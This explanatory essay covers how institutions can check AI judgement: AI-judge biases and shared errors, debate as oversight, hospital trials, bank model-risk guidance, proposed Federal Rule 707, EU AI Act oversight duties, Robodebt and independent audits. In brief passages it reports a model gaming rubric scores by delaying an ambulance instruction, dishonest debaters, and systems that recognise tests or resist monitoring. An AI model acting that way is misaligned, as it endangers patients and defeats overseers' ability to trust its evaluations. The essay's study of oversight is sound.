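AI judges can read far more than people can, but they have their own weaknesses. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) summarises earlier research on three of them. An AI judge's verdict can depend on which of two answers it reads first. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, and models that are better at recognising their own writing favour it more strongly.

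Testers can reduce these biases by showing each pair of answers in both orders and treating a verdict that changes as a tie, comparing answers of similar length, and choosing a judge from a different developer. None of this helps if judges from every developer prefer the same kind of answer for a bad reason.

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, may have found such a preference. The researchers had a model analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy in two ways. One version came from a single request. The other followed structured steps, such as identifying hidden assumptions and looking for what the documents left out. AI judges from three model families all scored the structured version higher, by 7.6% to 32.0%.

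Four human experts compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and kept closer to the facts, one preferred the structured version, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges gave the structured version its highest marks for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simple version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

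Four experts are too few to establish what most surgeons or defence analysts would prefer, but the split shows why agreement between the three model families is weak evidence of quality. A judge that can't identify which points an expert already knows may rate a well-organised list of them as insightful.

An AI judge given a rubric may not follow it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. The five scores left an average of about 55% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained, ranging from 26% for GPT-4o mini to about 90% for a version of DeepSeek's R1 with its reasoning turned off. Scores for most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished qualities such as safety and style. Newer models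 may follow a rubric more closely.

Small changes to the instructions can matter too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to judges' prompts. GPT-4o's summary scores passed their consistency test for relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but failed it for coherence.

In medicine, an AI judge's failures can be dangerous even when its scores look reasonable. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a system that advised on children's care, in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the same judges had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. In another study, developers trained a model on the sum of its rubric scores. The model could delay a crucial instruction, such as calling an ambulance,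 and make up the lost points by adding other advice.

### How much of a score comes from the judge?

Epstein uses wargames to study AI judges. In these military exercises, an adjudicator decides whether each player's move succeeds. The moves have no answer key, like many of the tasks AI judges grade. Epstein took 378 moves from nine games about an AI security incident and kept the original dice rolls, so any change in the outcome had to come from the adjudicator.

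An AI judge set the number that each roll had to reach. Under one method, it started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it. Under the other, it chose the number itself. Epstein considers this second method closest to the usual practice of giving an AI judge a rubric and asking for a score. The table shows how many outcomes changed when Epstein ran the same judge again or replaced it with another.

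| Change | Judge adjusts the rulebook's number | Judge chooses the number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Under either method, replacing the judge changed the outcome only about three percentage points more often than the judges' own randomness would, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. A team might therefore gain more stability by giving either judge a firmer starting point than by choosing carefully between them.

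Epstein also broke down the variation in the chances of success that judges assigned. The action itself accounted for 34.0%, the choice of judge for 1.0%, the method for 0.2%, and particular combinations of judge and method for 5.6%. The remaining 59.2% had no identified source, though some of it was random variation between runs. The choice of judge affected which actions succeeded but hardly changed how generous the rulings were on average.

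An average can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only eight. If a hospital used AI judges to grade clinical notes, the pass rate could stay similarly stable even if many individual notes switched between passing and failing.

The panel's members could also answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Their disagreements didn't help show which rulings departed from the rulebook either, since the ones on which they differed most were no more likely to do so.

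Epstein's paper has not been peer reviewed, and it examines one exercise, which his own project created. It measures only how stable the rulings are, so a judge that always chose the same wrong number would have looked perfect.

### When checkers miss the same faults

A second checker may catch faults that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. Out of 1,000 faults, the first misses 100 and the second catches 90 of those, leaving 10.

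Checkers with similar training may find the same faults difficult. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of all faults, but the second misses 60% of the ones that the first missed. Then 6% of faults get past both. That is six times the 1% a hospital would expect if it assumed the checkers' misses were independent, and more than a single checker with a 5% miss rate would let through.

AI judges seem to share many of their errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) took majority votes from panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five sets of questions. The majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of questions, depending on the set.

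On one set, a panel of 17 judges had to predict which chatbot answer users had preferred, and the majority was wrong 34% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, that rate would mean each judge was right only about 55% of the time. The majority of 17 independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would be wrong in only about 4% of cases. So the judges were either barely better than chance or often wrong together. This result doesn't show how much any two models' errors overlap, and some of the "errors" may be on questions where users themselves would disagree.

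Using different model families doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the study of children's care that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels that mixed models matched physicians no better than the best single judge did. Similarly, the language models that answered economists' survey questions agreed with one another much more often than the economists did.

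Ba and colleagues propose a way to find a panel of judges' doubtful verdicts without an answer key. Their score rises when the panel is divided, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' answers, or when small changes such as swapping the order alter the result. The panel's error rate was 34% across all the chatbot comparisons, but about 20% in the half that the score rated safest. On a set of knowledge questions, the corresponding rates were 23% and about 6%. A hospital could use such a score to decide which cases a person should review first. But the score may rate a case as safe if all the judges confidently make the same mistake and keep making it when the order changes.

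### Debate

Another approach is to have AI systems expose each other's mistakes. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a bad argument once the other debater has pointed it out, rather than find it alone. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

The best-known experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. The debaters had read a story that the judges had not, and a program checked whether their quotations appeared in it. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who read no debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

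These judges had a lot to gain from any honest information about the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate helped AI judges more than advice from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. A surgeon and an AI adviser often have the same patient file, but she lacks the ability to weigh what it contains.

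*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) extended the debate method to subjective questions. The researchers first measured what the models believed and then had them argue. The models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, which the researchers take as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

This advantage helps an assessor only if the models' beliefs are sound. If both debaters wrongly believe that a frail patient should have surgery, the one that argues for surgery will have the advantage. The other may never raise the strongest objection, because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share such a gap in knowledge.

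Debate can also fail when an argument is too long or complicated for either side to locate its flaw, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument from many plausible steps, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show which step is wrong. This is more worrying because people tend to be swayed by large numbers of claims, so a debate needs strict limits on length. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of tools for helping human evaluators, including debate, have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

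A debate also cannot settle a question of values. It could help a patient understand her choice, but the judge would simply pick the side whose priorities they shared.

### Trusting an answer that nobody can reproduce

People already trust some judgements that no person could have reached. No grandmaster can match the best chess engines, but anyone can see from the results of many games that the engines win, even without understanding the moves.

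A hospital could collect similar evidence, without first deciding whose reasoning is better, by studying the cases in which its surgeons and the AI disagree. When both options are medically acceptable and the patient consents, it could choose at random whether to follow the surgeon or the AI, and compare how the patients do. Suppose 90% of patients do well when the hospital follows the AI and 80% when it follows the surgeon. By the usual statistical standards, the hospital would need about 200 disagreements in each group to detect the difference. If the surgeon and the AI disagree about one patient in five, it would need about 2,000 patients in all.

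For work with less visible results, testers can plant errors and count how many each checker catches. If they plant 100 serious errors in clinical notes and two AI judges miss the same six, the testers have measured how much the judges' misses overlap instead of assuming they are independent. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, including omissions and convincing mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend that clinicians review a random sample of cases in which the judge and the clinicians agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The reviewers shouldn't know the AI judge's verdict, which could influence them.

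Test results support trust only in the kind of case that the testers tried. This evidence is stronger if the testers fixed the standard for success in advance, kept the test cases away from the developers, and had no sign that the system could recognise a test. Nobody can run tests like these for a one-off decision, such as going to war. An assessor can still check individual facts and calculations in the system's advice, but if she can't judge the advice as a whole, passing those checks doesn't show that it is better than her own judgement.

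## Can institutions tell when to rely on an AI's judgement?

A hospital can learn things about an AI adviser that a surgeon working alone cannot. One surgeon may disagree with the system a dozen times a year and never find out whether the system was right. A hospital with 40 such surgeons has about 480 disagreements a year to study. It can also follow up the patients, introduce the system on some wards before others, and demand test results from the supplier. But much of this evidence will exist only if the hospital plans to collect it before its surgeons start using the system.

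### The same system in two hospitals

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and find it 94% accurate on their own patients. Hospital A introduced it at random, so it can compare results with and without the AI. It also records every clinician override, watches for changes in the system's calibration, and keeps records that outsiders can audit. Hospital B let clinicians use the system wherever they found it helpful. It has no comparison group and no systematic record of overrides, so it knows only that the system is 94% accurate.

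Suppose Hospital A's doctors diagnose 91% of patients correctly without the system and 95% with it, a gain of 40 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Hospital B's doctors might have gone from 96% correct before the system arrived to 95% with it, and nobody there would know that they had become worse.

Hospital A can use its record of overrides to learn when to rely on the system. Suppose its clinicians overrule the system 200 times, and later tests show that they were right in 80 of those cases. Suppose also that 60 of the overrides concerned patients over 80 years old, and that the clinicians were right in 50 of those but in only 30 of the other 140. The hospital could tell its staff to trust their own opinion about very old patients and be slower to overrule the system about everybody else. From the total alone, it might have told them to overrule the system less for all patients. No single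 clinician would have seen enough cases to notice the difference. The hospital would also need to check a sample of the advice that clinicians accepted, because a record of overrides doesn't include the mistakes that nobody challenged.

Srivastava and Sah express an institution's choice as a rule. It should take a decision *D*, such as approving a system, only if

Conf(*D* | *E*) > *τ*(*D*)

where Conf is how confident the evidence *E* entitles it to be that the decision is justified, and *τ* is a threshold that it fixes in advance. The threshold should be higher when a mistake could kill someone. Good evidence has six properties in their account. The institution can observe the relevant outcomes, separate the system's effect from other causes, and change the system or switch it off. Outsiders can check the evidence, any stated confidence is well calibrated, and the evidence is still current.

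They don't specify how to calculate Conf, so the rule is only as good as the estimate used. They also conclude that institutions can't infer the right decision from outcomes alone. The hospital cases don't fully support that conclusion, since Hospital A's random comparison is itself evidence about outcomes, but they do show that an accuracy figure without a baseline is a poor reason to approve a system.

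Institutions can be as overconfident as people. Srivastava and Sah describe two organisations that are both 95% confident in their decisions about safety, though one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. A board could find out how often it is right by recording how its decisions turn out. But a hospital that approves three AI systems a year would take nearly seven years to collect 20 decisions, and it would have to discover which approvals had been mistakes.

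The evidence an institution needs to decide when to rely on an AI often exists but is scattered. In a typical organisation, one team monitors the model's errors, another its technical performance and a third its commercial value, and no one sees all three. Other evidence is lost permanently if nobody records it at the time. For example, a hospital can't reconstruct a year later what its doctors thought before they saw the AI's advice.

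### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks have long used statistical models to estimate losses, and their supervisors have had to decide what counts as a proper check of those models. For 15 years, the main American guidance was a letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April. Two other regulators issued the same text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's earlier guidance. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

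The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes several ways to check a model. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares its estimates with what happened. "Effective challenge" means criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

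A bank needs all of these because each can miss what another finds. Suppose a model learned to predict loan defaults from ten years of economic growth. Its predictions may match the outcomes until the first recession, but a reviewer can see beforehand that the data don't include one. Another model may be based on an excellent theory and still predict badly. A junior analyst may spot either problem, but this won't help if the head of lending can ignore her.

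These checks would be harder to apply to a language model that advises on business loans. The bank could count defaults among the loans it made, but it usually couldn't inspect the model's training data or list its assumptions. The guidance accepts that suppliers may keep their code and data secret, and suggests comparing a model with other models when a theoretical review is impractical. Comparing language models could give false reassurance, because different models often make the same mistakes.

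For now, the most developed checks in American finance don't formally cover the AI systems that write advice. A footnote in the SR 26-2 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on generative AI and on agents, which are systems that act by themselves.

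The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The regulators base the principles on supervisory experience and industry comments, and cite no study comparing banks that follow them with banks that don't.

### AI evidence in court

A court has to decide whether a jury may hear an AI's conclusion. Suppose the family of the woman with the blocked bowel sues her surgeon and offers an AI report concluding that the surgeon missed the signs of a dying bowel. If a human expert gave that opinion in an American federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the family to show that the opinion was more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The same rule covers an AI tool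 that an expert uses.

The rules of evidence have a gap when a party offers AI output without an expert witness. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's tests for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert.

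Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. The committee that drafts evidence rules published it for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to advance it, as its chair explains (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Some commentators had said there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. The committee revised the draft and would have to publish it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

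The committee heard from experts on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The revised draft still provides a useful list of questions for any institution. Did the training data represent people like the ones in this case? Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? Does it keep records, and can someone reproduce its output? Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it, and can the other side get access to it? The party offering the evidence would normally need an expert to explain how the system reached its result. If nobody can explain the result, the judge should usually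 exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate.

The AI report on the surgeon might fail even if the system is very good at diagnosing scans. Its validation would also have to cover the question in the lawsuit, which is whether a competent surgeon should have recognised the danger with the information the defendant had that night. A system that reads the file after the patient has died may overestimate how obvious the warning signs were, as people do.

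Bellin instead proposes using hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably wouldn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could type questions into a chatbot, but its replies might not show how it reached its first answer any more reliably than the reasons it originally gave.

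Critics of Rule 707 also object that the expense of technical experts would favour the richer side, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The article also reports that a trial lawyers' association feared the original wording would cover routine evidence such as location data. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" rather than "machine-generated" evidence, but it defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition could still cover a good deal of ordinary software.

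### The duty to oversee

The European Union has made oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide on jobs, credit or court cases, so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine
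- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to trained, competent people with enough authority.

None of this applies yet to most high-risk systems. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law has delayed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

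Some of the five abilities are much easier to verify than others. An inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system stops, but can't tell by looking at an overseer whether she is alert to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can verify the ability to override no better than a client can. That seems too pessimistic about obvious errors. An inspector could insert 20 seriously wrong recommendations into 200 cases, and if the overseer caught only five, her training certificate would be weak evidence that she can override the system when she should. The argument is stronger for close judgements, because nobody can plant an error where the right answer is unknown.

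*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) attributes the effectiveness of oversight to the system's design, the overseer and the working environment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A doctor on a night shift could have the power to overrule the system but no access to the scan it read. She could have both but be too tired to concentrate. Even if she were alert, she might lack fitting intentions because her clinic pays her by the number of cases she clears.

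Adding a person to every decision doesn't guarantee oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with an older EU privacy rule against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which naturally reads as requiring a person in each decision. An official who signs 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Those signatures may satisfy the older rule, but a colleague who studies patterns in the errors and can halt the system may protect people better without signing any decisions.

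### When oversight protects the system

Ineffective oversight can do harm, because it may persuade an institution to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, give a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for harm. The official who was supposed to catch the problem can be blamed instead.

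Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 benefit decisions wrong. An agency would normally reject it, but uses it because it expects staff to catch 80 of the errors, leaving an acceptable 20. If staff catch only 20, 80 wrong decisions get through. Staff review reduced the number of errors, but expecting too much of it led the agency to use an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, which left the people wrongly refused benefits worse off.

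In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a risk score from a program whose workings were a trade secret, provided that the judges received written warnings about the score and did not treat it as decisive. The ruling assumes that a judge who has read the warnings can tell how much weight to give the score without knowing how it was calculated.

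Article 14 may carry the same danger, because human oversight could lead people to trust a system more than they should if the overseer rarely catches its errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that the EU also hopes oversight will build trust and encourage organisations to adopt AI. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted a system more when they heard that a human was involved.

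Laux agrees with Green that overseers are unreliable, but he would design institutions to allow for this, much as democracies limit the power of officials instead of assuming that they will behave well. Someone would also have to oversee the overseers. The research on effective oversight suggests another reply, that Green's evidence counts more against relying on tired, badly informed people who approve one case after another than against relying on people with time, information and authority.

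Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight, so these replies are closer to his position than they first appear. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. A weakness of his proposal is that the public review depends on the agency revealing what it knows.

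### Robodebt

Before Australia's best-known automated welfare scheme, Robodebt, began, the government had advice that it was unlawful. Robodebt demanded money from benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019. The scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income that people had reported every fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better records, it spread the annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

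Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and received a benefit of $500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income in that time. She earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If an income of $1,000 would have disqualified her, the calculation shows 13 overpayments of $500 and a debt of $6,500, even though she owes nothing.

Until Robodebt, staff often asked employers for records before raising a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to find old payslips and prove they owed nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, established who had received which warnings.

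| When | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department | Advised that averaging didn't fit the law, which calculates benefits by the fortnight |
| Early 2015 | Ministers in cabinet | Received a proposal stating that no change in the law was necessary |
| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal | Ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt |
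| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints | Criticised the scheme's fairness and communication but didn't declare it unlawful |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Wrote draft advice that averaging was unlawful, which the department never had finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Advised that the debts had no proper legal basis |
| November 2019 | The government | Conceded a test case in the Federal Court |

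In 2020 the government announced that it would repay A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

People could find the fault without understanding a complicated algorithm. A recipient with her payslips could see that her own debt was wrong, but couldn't know how many other people had the same problem. The tribunal could cancel a debt but couldn't stop the scheme, and it didn't publish decisions of this kind. The department neither appealed against Carney's rulings, which might have produced a public precedent, nor changed the scheme to follow them. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but relied on officials for information, and the commission found that some of them had tried to mislead him.

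The department therefore had the kind of information that Hospital A collects. Every successful appeal was in effect a recorded override, and the department could have checked a random sample of debts against payslips at any time. But the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. The lawyers who objected in 2014 had the expertise for what bank supervisors call effective challenge, but they lacked the influence to stop the scheme.

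A similar failure by a language model would be harder to trace. Robodebt made one mistake that could be written as a line of arithmetic. A model that assessed benefit claims might make the same mistake in thousands of cases but give each person a different, well-written reason, so a tribunal would find it hard to see that the cases shared a mistake.

### Who does the checking

Robodebt's officials were largely checking their own scheme, and AI developers are often in the same position. They usually choose the tests for a new model, run them and decide what to publish, so customers can't tell what they left out. The published results can still be informative. OpenAI, for instance, published unflattering findings about how hard GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is to monitor.

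Srivastava and Sah propose separating the people who produce evidence from those who verify it and those who make the decision, as in financial auditing. Separation alone isn't enough, because a separate team that lacks technical knowledge may approve whatever the developers send it. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than the structure of the department that carries it out.

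There is experimental evidence that the way auditors are hired affects their honesty, though it comes from pollution audits of factories rather than audits of AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

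An auditor can't remeasure whether a frail patient should have had surgery the way anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's smoke. But a second auditor could recheck many other things about an AI system, such as whether the developer reported all its tests, whether the incident records are complete, and how many planted errors the system's monitors catch.

AI companies have promised outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Evaluators inside a company could see how a model behaves in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. They would also depend on the company for access, as the Ombudsman depended on Australian officials. Their usefulness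 will depend on who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish criticism without permission, and what happens if they object to a release.

Illinois is due to require audits starting in 2028. Even an independent audit can provide little evidence about an AI's judgement, for example if the auditors confirm that a developer followed its own safety procedures but don't test whether those procedures work.

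Embedded evaluators, the Illinois audits and Article 14's duties have no results to assess yet, but random comparisons and planted errors are established ways of measuring what a system and its reviewers do. A hospital could use both now. It could also require the supplier, in its next contract, to announce every change to the model, so that the surgeons' record of overrides doesn't mix the results of two different systems.
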